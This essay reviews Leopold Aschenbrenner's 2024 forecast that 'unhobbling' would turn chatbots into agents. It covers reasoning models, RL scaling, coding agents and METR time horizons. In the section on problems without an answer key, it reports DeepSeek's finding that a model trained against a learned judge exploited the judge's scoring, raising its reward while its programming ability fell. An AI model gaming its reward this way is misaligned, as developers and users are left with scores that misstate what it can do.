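# Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast that "unhobbling" would turn chatbots into agents

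## What the essay predicted, and on what evidence

"Unhobbling" is Leopold Aschenbrenner's word for changes that let an AI model use abilities it already has, such as letting it reason in steps or giving it a web browser. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on the coming decade of AI. He predicted that unhobbling would matter about as much as larger training runs, and that it would turn chatbots into something like remote coworkers by 2027.

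The forecast concerns large language models. A developer first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and may well follow a question with more questions. A chatbot is a base model trained further to give useful replies. An agent pursues a task over many steps, running programs, reading files and using the results to choose its next action.

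### Compute, algorithms and unhobbling

Aschenbrenner makes his case in the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He extrapolates from the progress between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which he likens to a preschooler, and GPT-4 (2023), which he likens to a smart high-schooler. He asks what drove that progress and estimates how much further the same factors would increase by the end of 2027. He measures the increases in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, where one OOM is a factor of ten and half an OOM is about a factor of three.

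Compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is the easiest part to measure. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, several thousand times more. Over the longer run, compute grew by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. Algorithmic efficiency measures the gains from better training methods. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the calculation counts as one OOM. Evidence from image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and a noisier estimate for language models, suggested that efficiency also improved by about half an OOM a year. Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency gives "effective compute".

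If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, together they add four OOMs in four years. Aschenbrenner's best guess was closer to five, a factor of 100,000, within a range of three to six. The extra OOM seems to come from compute. He thought it very likely that compute would grow by two more OOMs by the end of 2027, and plausible that it would grow by three if someone built a cluster costing over $100 billion.

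Unhobbling and algorithmic efficiency both come from researchers' ideas, but Aschenbrenner treats them separately. Algorithmic efficiency covers ideas that produce a better base model with the same compute, while unhobbling covers ideas that get more out of a base model, often with a small fraction of the compute used to train it. He illustrates unhobbling with a person who must answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. The same person would score higher with scratch paper, without being any cleverer.

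The distinction is unclear in places. Several items on his list involve further training, which alters the model itself, and he describes longer context as effectively a gain in compute efficiency. It is hard to tell from outside whether further training brings out a latent ability or creates a new one, so classing a later training method as unhobbling is a judgement call.

Aschenbrenner is more guarded about the size of the effect than about its importance. He calls unhobbling the hardest of his categories to quantify, gives it no annual rate, and leaves it off his main graph of effective compute. He says only that the gains so far were "at least on a roughly similar magnitude" as those from compute and algorithms.

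### The gains on record in 2024

Aschenbrenner's evidence is a list of techniques that had already worked. One of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made ChatGPT usable. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment, raters judged a small model with RLHF as good as a model more than 100 times larger without it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues pointed out that RLHF optimises for rater preference, and they found no gain in the same experiment on many ordinary language benchmarks. The hundredfold gain is in how much people like the answers, which is commercially important, rather than in what the model can do.

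Chain of thought means having the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Aschenbrenner estimates that this helps as much on mathematics and reasoning problems as increasing compute more than tenfold. The survey by Davidson and colleagues reports gains close to this on two sets of mathematics word problems, where Google's PaLM model improved more from chain of thought than from a roughly ninefold increase in size. Gains on other mathematics tests were smaller, and so were the estimates from more recent models. Part of the explanation is that Google had trained the largest PaLM too little for its size, which made increasing the model's size look less effective.

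Scaffolding is software around a model that organises its work. One copy of the model might draft a plan, another propose solutions and another criticise them. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with scaffolding beat GPT-4 without it, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that the scaffold used about 80 times as much compute per problem. Aschenbrenner also cites SWE-bench, a test built from real software engineering tasks. GPT-4 solved about 2% of them alone and 14–23% with the scaffolding of Devin, an early coding agent.

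Aschenbrenner gives no figure for the gain from tools such as calculators and browsers, but Davidson and colleagues do. They report that Toolformer, a small model trained to use five tools, beat a version of GPT-3 trained with 20 times the compute on questions of fact, arithmetic and dates. Its translation barely improved, even though it could use a translation system.

Aschenbrenner's evidence on context length is mostly the growth of the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. GPT-3 could handle about 2,000 tokens, GPT-4 at its release 32,000, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro over a million. Gemini learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials in its context window. Finally, he cites post-training, which is training done after the base model is complete. He reports that between GPT-4's release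 and mid-2024, post-training raised the model's score from about 50% to 72% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from about 40% to 50% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions.

Aschenbrenner cites Epoch AI for the.claim that such gains typically range from 5 to 30 times. Epoch AI's summary of the Davidson survey does give that range, but only "for relevant benchmarks". The survey measures each technique by its compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and instead took results from published papers, whose authors had reason to choose flattering tests. They warn that many of the gains are narrow and that combining several techniques probably yields less than the product of their separate gains.

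A gain of 5 to 30 times is about 0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), while Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Several techniques would have to combine almost perfectly to match that, which Davidson and colleagues doubt. A more serious problem for a forecast about agents is that a bare language model cannot browse the web or run code at all, so no amount of extra training would bring it level with an agent on such tasks, and the ratio C′/C becomes meaningless. Davidson and colleagues therefore leave most agent scaffolds without an estimate, and the best available measure of unhobbling fails at the step from chatbot to agent.

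METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, had tested GPT-4 as an agent. According to Aschenbrenner, GPT-4's success rate on METR's tasks rose from 5% for the base model to 20% for the version OpenAI first released, and then to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolding. METR reported 5% and 38% for the first and last of these. It also found that OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 30% with METR's simplest scaffold. Adding better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight candidate actions at each step, raised the rate by another 8 percentage points, which was not a statistically significant gain.

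Most of the measured gain came from OpenAI's further training, which helped about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did. This is good evidence for unhobbling in Aschenbrenner's broad sense, but much weaker evidence that outsiders could get a capable agent by building software around a finished model. METR tentatively concluded that large gains from such software are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model for agent work. The test also only partly measured agent work, since question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of its weight.

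### From chatbot to coworker

Aschenbrenner thought the models of 2024 were still badly hobbled, and he listed five limits:

- They had no long-term memory.
- They could not use a computer, beyond a few separate tools.
- They mostly answered without working anything out first.
- They could manage only short exchanges, and could not go away for a day or a week and come back with a report or a finished piece of code.
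- They knew almost nothing about the particular user or company.

Aschenbrenner's remedy has three parts, one of which is "onboarding", or giving the model memory and knowledge of the company. He compared GPT-4 to a bright new employee five minutes after arrival, who has read none of the documents and met none of the team. That employee is useful a month later, and he thought a very long context might do the same for a model.

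Test-time compute, the compute a model uses while working on a problem, addresses hasty answers and short exchanges. It is the most quantitative part of the forecast. Aschenbrenner treats each token as a word of inner monologue and assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. A working week is therefore 100 × 60 × 40 = 240,000 tokens. His table matches amounts of output to human working time, and the second column here gives the calculated time for the low end of each row.

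| Tokens used | Time at 100 tokens a minute (low end) | Aschenbrenner's equivalent | Increase over 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 1 minute | A few minutes | None (ChatGPT in 2024) |
| Thousands | 10 minutes | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | 1 hour 40 minutes | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | About 2 workdays | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Just over 4 workweeks | Multiple months | 4 OOMs |

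The arithmetic holds up, given that each row spans a factor of ten. A three-week project would take about 720,000 tokens, which puts the remote worker he had in mind between the last two rows. The assumption of 100 tokens a minute is less certain. It is his rough guess from introspection, and much human thought never takes the form of words. Aschenbrenner knew that the table shows only how long a model would have to keep going, not whether the later tokens would be any good. Models of the time could read long texts but went "off the rails" when they had to produce them, and he supposed that a modest amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) might teach them to plan and to catch their own errors.

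Aschenbrenner used a result from board games to estimate how much the extra working time would improve performance. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero, a game-playing program, on Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones found that compute used during play could replace training compute at a steady rate. As Aschenbrenner reads the result, about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute at test time improves performance as much as 1 OOM more in training. Four OOMs of test-time compute would then be equivalent to 4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 OOMs of training compute. He rounds this to three and compares it to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

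Jones was surprised by how easily compute during play could replace compute during training. He suggested that this was because the program has to find a good move for only one position during play, while training has to prepare it for every position. That reasoning could carry over to language models. But Hex has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can search ahead and check whether a line of play succeeds. A model halfway through a market analysis has no comparable way to check whether it has gone wrong. Aschenbrenner made the conversion conditional on a similar relationship holding for language models, and in 2024 nobody had shown that it did across four orders of magnitude.

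Aschenbrenner considered computer use the most straightforward of the three ingredients. He expected models that handle images as well as text to learn to operate a screen as people do, so they could join video calls, send email and work in ordinary office software. With all three ingredients in place, he expected a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, gets the same briefing as a new employee, and completes projects of several weeks alone. He thought this would need a better base model than GPT-4, though possibly not a much better one.

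### The dates, and how firmly he held them

Aschenbrenner attached several dates to all this, and people who quote the forecast tend to run them together.

| Date | Claim | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI systems outpace college graduates | Flat prediction |
| By 2027 | Models can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | "Strikingly plausible" |
| By 2027 | People have something more like an agent or coworker than a chatbot | Flat prediction |
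| By 2027 | AGI, able to automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely | "On course" |
| 2027/28 | Agents "start to widely automate" software engineering and other cognitive jobs | Flat prediction, but only of a start |

Aschenbrenner's claims differ in both strength and content. An event can be "strikingly plausible" and still have a less than even chance of happening, whereas "on course" makes AGI the expected result if nothing goes wrong. Doing one demanding job is also a lower bar than being able to do nearly every desk job. Both of those claims concern what a system could do, while "start to widely automate" concerns what employers do with it. Aschenbrenner expected that companies might be slow to fit the intermediate systems into their work, so the systems could become capable on schedule with little visible change in most offices. His window for the rise in capability runs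 to the end of 2027, and the claim about automation extends a year beyond that.

He also described how the forecast could fail. He wrote that the error bars were large and that developers might run out of good training data before finding a way round the shortage. Unhobbling might also stop short, leaving "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, complained that Aschenbrenner placed such qualifiers behind much more definite headline claims. The complaint is fair about emphasis, but the caveat about chatbots is specific and describes the outcome that would count most directly against the forecast.

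### Objections in 2024

One early objection drew on everyday experience with AI coding assistants, which suggested that the gap between chatbot and agent would be hard to close. Context windows had grown enormously, but the benefit had been modest. Programmers spent less effort giving the model the relevant code, yet it still lost track of what it was doing partway through a long answer. If that was the real obstacle, neither a longer context nor access to a computer would remove it. The forecast then depended on test-time compute, where Aschenbrenner's proposal for keeping a model on track came close to restating the problem. He suggests in the main text of the chapter that "a small amount of RL" might be enough, but grants in a footnote that the ability will require a new kind of training. The objection was sound as criticism of the argument but a poor predictor of events, since OpenAI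 announced its reasoning models o1 and o3 before the end of the year.

Kannegieter, writing for the legal and security site Lawfare in August 2024, questioned whether such agents would be reliable. He argued that access to a browser does not give a model the judgement to pick the right source, and that chain of thought helps only if the model picks the right sub-questions and answers each one correctly. An AI researcher that invents even a small share of its findings and then builds on them would soon produce nothing useful. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and no one corrects the failures, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. Aschenbrenner expected models to learn to notice and fix their own mistakes, which would stop the errors from compounding. Kannegieter saw no reason to expect this, and noted that the arguments for unhobbling were mostly phrased conditionally,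 with wording such as "could" and "seems possible". He tied this to a broader claim that language models cannot reason at all, which was the part of his case most open to challenge.

Other critics objected to the measurements. They argued that anyone with the right records can count training compute but nobody can count orders of magnitude of unhobbling, and that combining the two in one exponential trend makes the guess about unhobbling seem more reliable than it is. This is largely right. Aschenbrenner admitted that unhobbling was hard to quantify, and compute-equivalent gain is a real unit only for tasks that a bare model can attempt. The vagueness also made his claim hard to refute. When someone named a task that a high-schooler could do and GPT-4 could not, he could blame the failure on hobbling, and no measurement available in 2024 would have settled the matter. His prediction about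 agents is much easier to test. It will be right if, by the end of 2027, a company can brief an agent as it would a new employee and leave it alone with a project for several weeks.

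## Reasoning models: the test-time compute prediction

Three months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, OpenAI released a preview of o1, and in December 2024 it announced a successor, o3. Both are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to write long chains of thought before answering. They come closest to directly testing his claim that letting a model work longer on a problem could replace a large increase in training compute.

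### Reinforcement learning on chains of thought

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1's training only in outline. The company says the model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one failed. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which makes the mechanism easier to follow.

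DeepSeek started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and set it problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics questions with a single final answer and programming exercises with tests. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem. An attempt earns a reward *r* for a correct answer and for keeping to the required format, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of its group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

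Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. No person shows the model how to reason. But if all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

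The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 71.0% on AIME 2024, a competition exam for strong American high-school students. The base model had scored 15.6%, and DeepSeek did no new pretraining in between. During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek had asked only for reasoning followed by an answer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. This is almost literally what Aschenbrenner had described when he suggested that RL might teach a model to write "that doesn't look right, let me double check that".

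One weakness of DeepSeek's result as evidence is that some of the reasoning that RL brought out may have come from other companies' chatbots. The web pages used to train the base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek concedes that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its main model at the time. These are scores for a single attempt at each question:

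| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

In its main text, OpenAI reports GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% instead of 9.3%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's AIME score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored higher overall than the PhD-level experts OpenAI recruited to answer the same questions. Aschenbrenner had correctly expected models to beat GPQA within a generation or two.

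OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's AIME accuracy, one against RL compute and one against test-time compute. Both are close to straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in compute adds a roughly constant number of percentage points. Aschenbrenner needed this kind of relationship, which in 2024 he had only for a board game.

### What o3 did with more compute

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that require the solver to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o scored 5%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, found only modest scores for o1. A preview version of o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

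The cheaper run cost about $26 per puzzle and the more expensive one about $4,560, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5. The dollar figures for o3 are uncertain because OpenAI had not set a price for it, so ARC Prize had to base one on other models' prices. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an initial cost of $6,677 for a run on 400 public puzzles, but ARC Prize later revised that figure to ten times as much.

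The token counts are more informative. o3 made 6 attempts at each puzzle in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the more expensive one, averaging about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both. Aschenbrenner's table equates tens of thousands of tokens with half a workday and puts them two orders of magnitude above ChatGPT in 2024. So a model had covered two of his four orders of magnitude within about six months. The more expensive run used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, which is beyond the end of his table, but it divided them among many separate attempts, whereas he had in mind a single effort that builds on itself for weeks.

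The extra attempts also bought little. A 172-fold increase is about 2.2 OOMs, and it added 12 percentage points.

There are two reasons to discount the ARC scores. First, OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the test's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize could not tell how much that helped. Second, the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version. According to The Decoder, it scored 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings, still far above GPT-4o, and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor.

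### Was "a small amount of RL" enough?

Reinforcement learning (RL) added little to the compute used to train the first reasoning models. DeepSeek used about 101,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero, which it priced at $202,000. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes the company's report as giving 2.788 million GPU-hours for training DeepSeek-V3, so the RL added less than 4%. OpenAI has published no comparable number. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord guesses that RL added about 1% to the cost of training the first such models.

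Later developers could train reasoning models even more cheaply. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists DeepScaleR, a reasoning model whose makers reported spending about $4,500. That figure leaves out most of the cost, because they built it on one of DeepSeek's existing reasoning models.

OpenAI and its competitors went on to use much more RL. Ord estimates that o3 used about ten times as much as o1, and he thinks GPT-5 probably used ten times as much again. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL had taken about as much compute as pretraining. Ord estimates that by October 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They could do this only because they had started with almost no RL. Once RL and pretraining cost the same, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost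 by 5.5.

Aschenbrenner was therefore right that it would take little to get a model to reason at length, but he was too optimistic if he meant that a little RL would also be enough for projects of several weeks. His wording ("perhaps a small amount") allows either reading.

### The exchange rate between thinking and training

Aschenbrenner's estimate that four OOMs of test-time compute might be worth three OOMs of training compute came from a study of the board game Hex. For language models, Ord uses a slightly worse rate, three OOMs of test-time compute for two of training, which would make four OOMs worth about 2.7. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Ord takes his rate partly from the same Hex study and partly from an estimate by Epoch AI.

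Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, came closer to a direct measurement in August 2024. They found that extra test-time compute could let a small language model beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems that the small model sometimes solved already. GPT-2 would presumably fail AIME however many tokens it produced, so the exchange rate can hold only for tasks that a model can nearly do. This limit matters for the forecast because a project of several weeks may well include steps that are harder than that.

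The o1 graphs cannot settle the matter because they compare test-time compute with RL and leave out pretraining. From their slopes, Ord finds that 100 times more test-time compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more at test time. Ord combines this with the three-for-two rate to get his most pessimistic estimate. By that estimate, a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in test-time compute or a millionfold increase in RL compute.

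Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises treating the 10,000-fold figure with caution. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the graphs have few points, and better algorithms can change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, an improved RL method gained accuracy more than twice as fast as the algorithm DeepSeek used. This sound objection applies equally to using the graphs in Aschenbrenner's favour. His conversion remains plausible over one or two orders of magnitude but unproven over four.

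His comparison also leaves out the fact that a developer pays for training once but for test-time compute every time somebody asks a question. Ord calculates that in one early case RL let a model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer, and that most of the improvement came from this extra length. The cost of each answer rises in proportion. Epoch AI accepts much of this but points out that the price of any given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Even at the newer model's higher price per token, the cost had fallen about threefold in eight months. A company can therefore wait for last year's ability to get cheaper, but has to pay for the long chains of thought if it wants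 the best available.

### Problems without an answer key

The table of o1's results suggests a limit to the gains, which were very large in mathematics and physics, modest in biology, and small on a test of general knowledge where GPT-4o was already strong. In OpenAI's blind comparisons of replies, people strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

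DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison, because it tested its main model, R1, after each stage of training. The stage of RL on reasoning raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. Over the same stage, the score on ArenaHard, which rates answers to difficult user requests, fell from 77.0 to 73.2, and the score on another test of general helpfulness rose by only about six points. The large improvements in helpfulness came after DeepSeek added rewards based on human preferences and training on writing and other general tasks.

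The method is hard to extend to such tasks because it needs a reliable mark for every attempt. DeepSeek could not find a fixed rule for marking essays. When it used a second model to judge helpfulness, the model in training learned to exploit the judge's scoring, and its reward rose while its performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore limited this kind of training to hundreds of steps, compared with thousands for R1-Zero, and described scaling it up as an open problem.

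That was the position in early 2025. According to Epoch AI, by February 2026 much of the effort had moved to applying RL beyond mathematics and programming, and RL had enabled models to do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of test-time compute. Developers can often make a messy job checkable by building a practice environment with a clear test of success. It is still uncertain how much office work they can treat this way, which matters a great deal for the remote worker, whose assignments seldom have a known correct answer.

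### How much of it was foresight?

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Philipp Dubach rates this prediction highly. In his view, Aschenbrenner inferred from research on game-playing programs a category of model that did not yet exist, when even the AI labs had not agreed on test-time compute. Dubach grants that people in San Francisco's AI circles know more than outsiders about what the labs are doing, but he still sees real foresight in the prediction.

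The allowance should probably be larger. Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until spring 2024. The fact sheet *o1* (2024) estimates that OpenAI trained the model between February and June of that year, which would mean that o1 was in training before he left. The estimate comes from outside the company and could be wrong by months. No public evidence shows what he knew, and he may have known little about the project because he worked on alignment.

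Much of the idea was already public when Aschenbrenner wrote his essay. Reuters had reported in November 2023 on Q*, an OpenAI project that could solve some mathematics problems. The project's later name, Strawberry, reached the press only in July 2024, after the essay. ARC Prize notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted at similar research in June 2023. DeepSeek cites earlier papers on rewarding a model for individual steps of reasoning, and Hunter Lightman, the first author of one of them, later worked on o1. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading labs. Aschenbrenner himself added a footnote to his complaint that models did not think before they spoke, saying that people were working on it.

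Aschenbrenner's own contribution was to say publicly how large the effect might be and to connect it with agents that work alone for weeks. The prediction was far from obvious, since Kannegieter, writing two months later with the same public record, expected that models would not learn to correct themselves. But if Aschenbrenner relied on inside knowledge, or even well-informed gossip, about the next product, the prediction is poor evidence that he can foresee the state of AI three years ahead, as his claims about 2027 require.

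### What counts as unhobbling

Several people have tried to score the forecast by estimating how much of the progress since GPT-4 came from unhobbling. A June 2025 audit of the essay's numbers put the gain from unhobbling at about 0.56 OOMs a year (range 0.2 to 0.9) and found this in line with the forecast. The audit quotes the essay as predicting about half an OOM a year from unhobbling, but Aschenbrenner's chapter contains no such sentence, and its half-OOM rates are for compute and algorithmic efficiency.

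The audit's estimate of 0.56 is best ignored because it treats R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 71.0% as a 4.5-fold gain, and a ratio of test scores is not a ratio of compute. Scores are capped at 100%, so a model that starts at 15.6% cannot improve more than 6.4-fold on that measure, however much compute the same improvement would otherwise have required.

AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) asks whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if the jump in ability arrived by the end of 2027 but came entirely from unhobbling, and whether that would mean language models were about to reach a plateau. The reviewer found GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, underwhelming, but thought o3 was at least as big a leap as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that GPT-4.5 used about ten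 times more pretraining than its predecessors and that OpenAI soon retired it.

Aschenbrenner would be right about the outcome but partly wrong about the reason. He told readers to trust straight lines on a graph, but unhobbling was the one source of progress he did not plot. His essay also gives some support to the worry about a plateau, since he concedes that unhobbling gains are "likely finite". Ord went further in October 2025, predicting that cheap RL scaling would end after one more tenfold increase.

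It is unclear how much of the algorithmic progress was unhobbling, and probably no one could now work it out. Under Aschenbrenner's definition, unhobbling brings out abilities that a base model already has, often for a fraction of the compute used in pretraining. R1-Zero fits this definition well, because its training took little compute and it learned only from problems that the base model could sometimes solve. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* also argues that RL brings out existing abilities, and its subtitle describes RL as "sparse policy selection, not capability learning". The definition is a poor fit for a model like Grok 4, whose RL took about as much compute as pretraining, and for the tasks that Epoch AI says models could not do before RL, however long they reasoned.

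Developers also train other models on the output of models trained with RL. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by its larger models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than the same model trained directly with RL. If a developer includes such examples in the pretraining data for its next base model, a gain from unhobbling will look like a gain from a better base model.

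Aschenbrenner discusses reinforcement learning in two places in his chapter. Under unhobbling, he describes it as the small extra step that might teach a model to check its work. In his discussion of the training data shortage, he describes it as a possible way to keep improving the base models themselves, and he expects the labs to spend billions of dollars on it.

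## Coding agents: the prediction of long independent work

Aschenbrenner's remote worker would have to work alone for weeks, and AI companies have come closest to that in software. Code suits RL well because a computer can test it. His one example in 2024 was Devin, which the start-up Cognition presented as an AI software engineer, and he admitted in Situational Awareness that he did not know how well it worked. In January 2025, three researchers at the AI company Answer.AI reported on a month of testing Devin on 20 tasks. It completed three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. The researchers could not tell in advance which tasks it would complete.

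Two later agents became popular with programmers. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex that spring. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that by September Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year, after usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

### How a coding agent works

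Suppose a programmer reports that an online shop charges tax twice on some orders. Claude Code and Codex both handle such a request in a loop. The model writes a command, the software around it runs the command, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next one. A typical run goes like this:

1. The agent searches the repository (the project's files and their history) for the tax calculation and reads the relevant code.
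2. It drafts a plan, which the programmer may want to approve.
3. It edits the files.
4. It runs the project's tests, and perhaps adds a new one that reproduces the double charge.
5. If a test fails, it reads the error message, changes the code and tries again.
6. It submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before merging it into the project.

The scaffolding supplies the loop, the file editor, a way to run commands, and the rules about which commands need permission. It also shortens the record of the work when the context window fills up. The model learns in training to decide which file to open, what an error message means, and when the job is finished. OpenAI said it trained the first Codex model, a version of o3, with RL on real programming tasks.

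Devin already had a command line, a code editor and a browser in 2024, so the later improvement probably came more from training than from scaffolding. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several scaffolds that METR staff choose from when they test a new model, including Claude Code, Codex and some much simpler ones. A larger role for training fits Aschenbrenner's guess that RL would teach models to plan and correct themselves, but it fits less well with his use of Devin as evidence of what GPT-4 could do with scaffolding.

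### From SWE-bench to code that people would accept

SWE-bench gives an agent a repository and a real bug report or feature request, then runs hidden tests on the agent's changes. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked for clear instructions and fair tests. GPT-4o solved 33% of them with the best scaffold of the time. (Devin's 14–23% came from the unfiltered benchmark, so the figures are not directly comparable.)

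The best score had reached about 72% by spring 2025, after which progress slowed. Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted 85% by mid-2025 in *AI 2027*, a scenario they wrote with others, but the best score by then was 74.5%. It reached 81% by the end of the year, below the 88% that respondents to a forecasting survey had expected. Part of the slowdown came from the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that many of the tasks models still failed had faulty tests and that models had seen some of the solutions in training. It recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

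FrontierCode 2.0, another newer benchmark, measures whether the maintainers of an open-source project would merge the model's code. This is a stricter standard than passing tests, since code that passes can still be badly organised or hard to maintain. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *"全球最强模型"又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 49.1% at its highest compute setting, and that its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%. The best models solve most of the older test but fail to meet a maintainer's standard about half the time.

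### METR's time horizons

None of these scores says how long a piece of work an agent can handle. METR proposed a measure of that in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

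probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

The horizon has grown faster each year. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, for the best public models in February and March 2026. The 80% horizon was about an hour and a half.

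By then the tasks were becoming too easy for the models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the updated horizon for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

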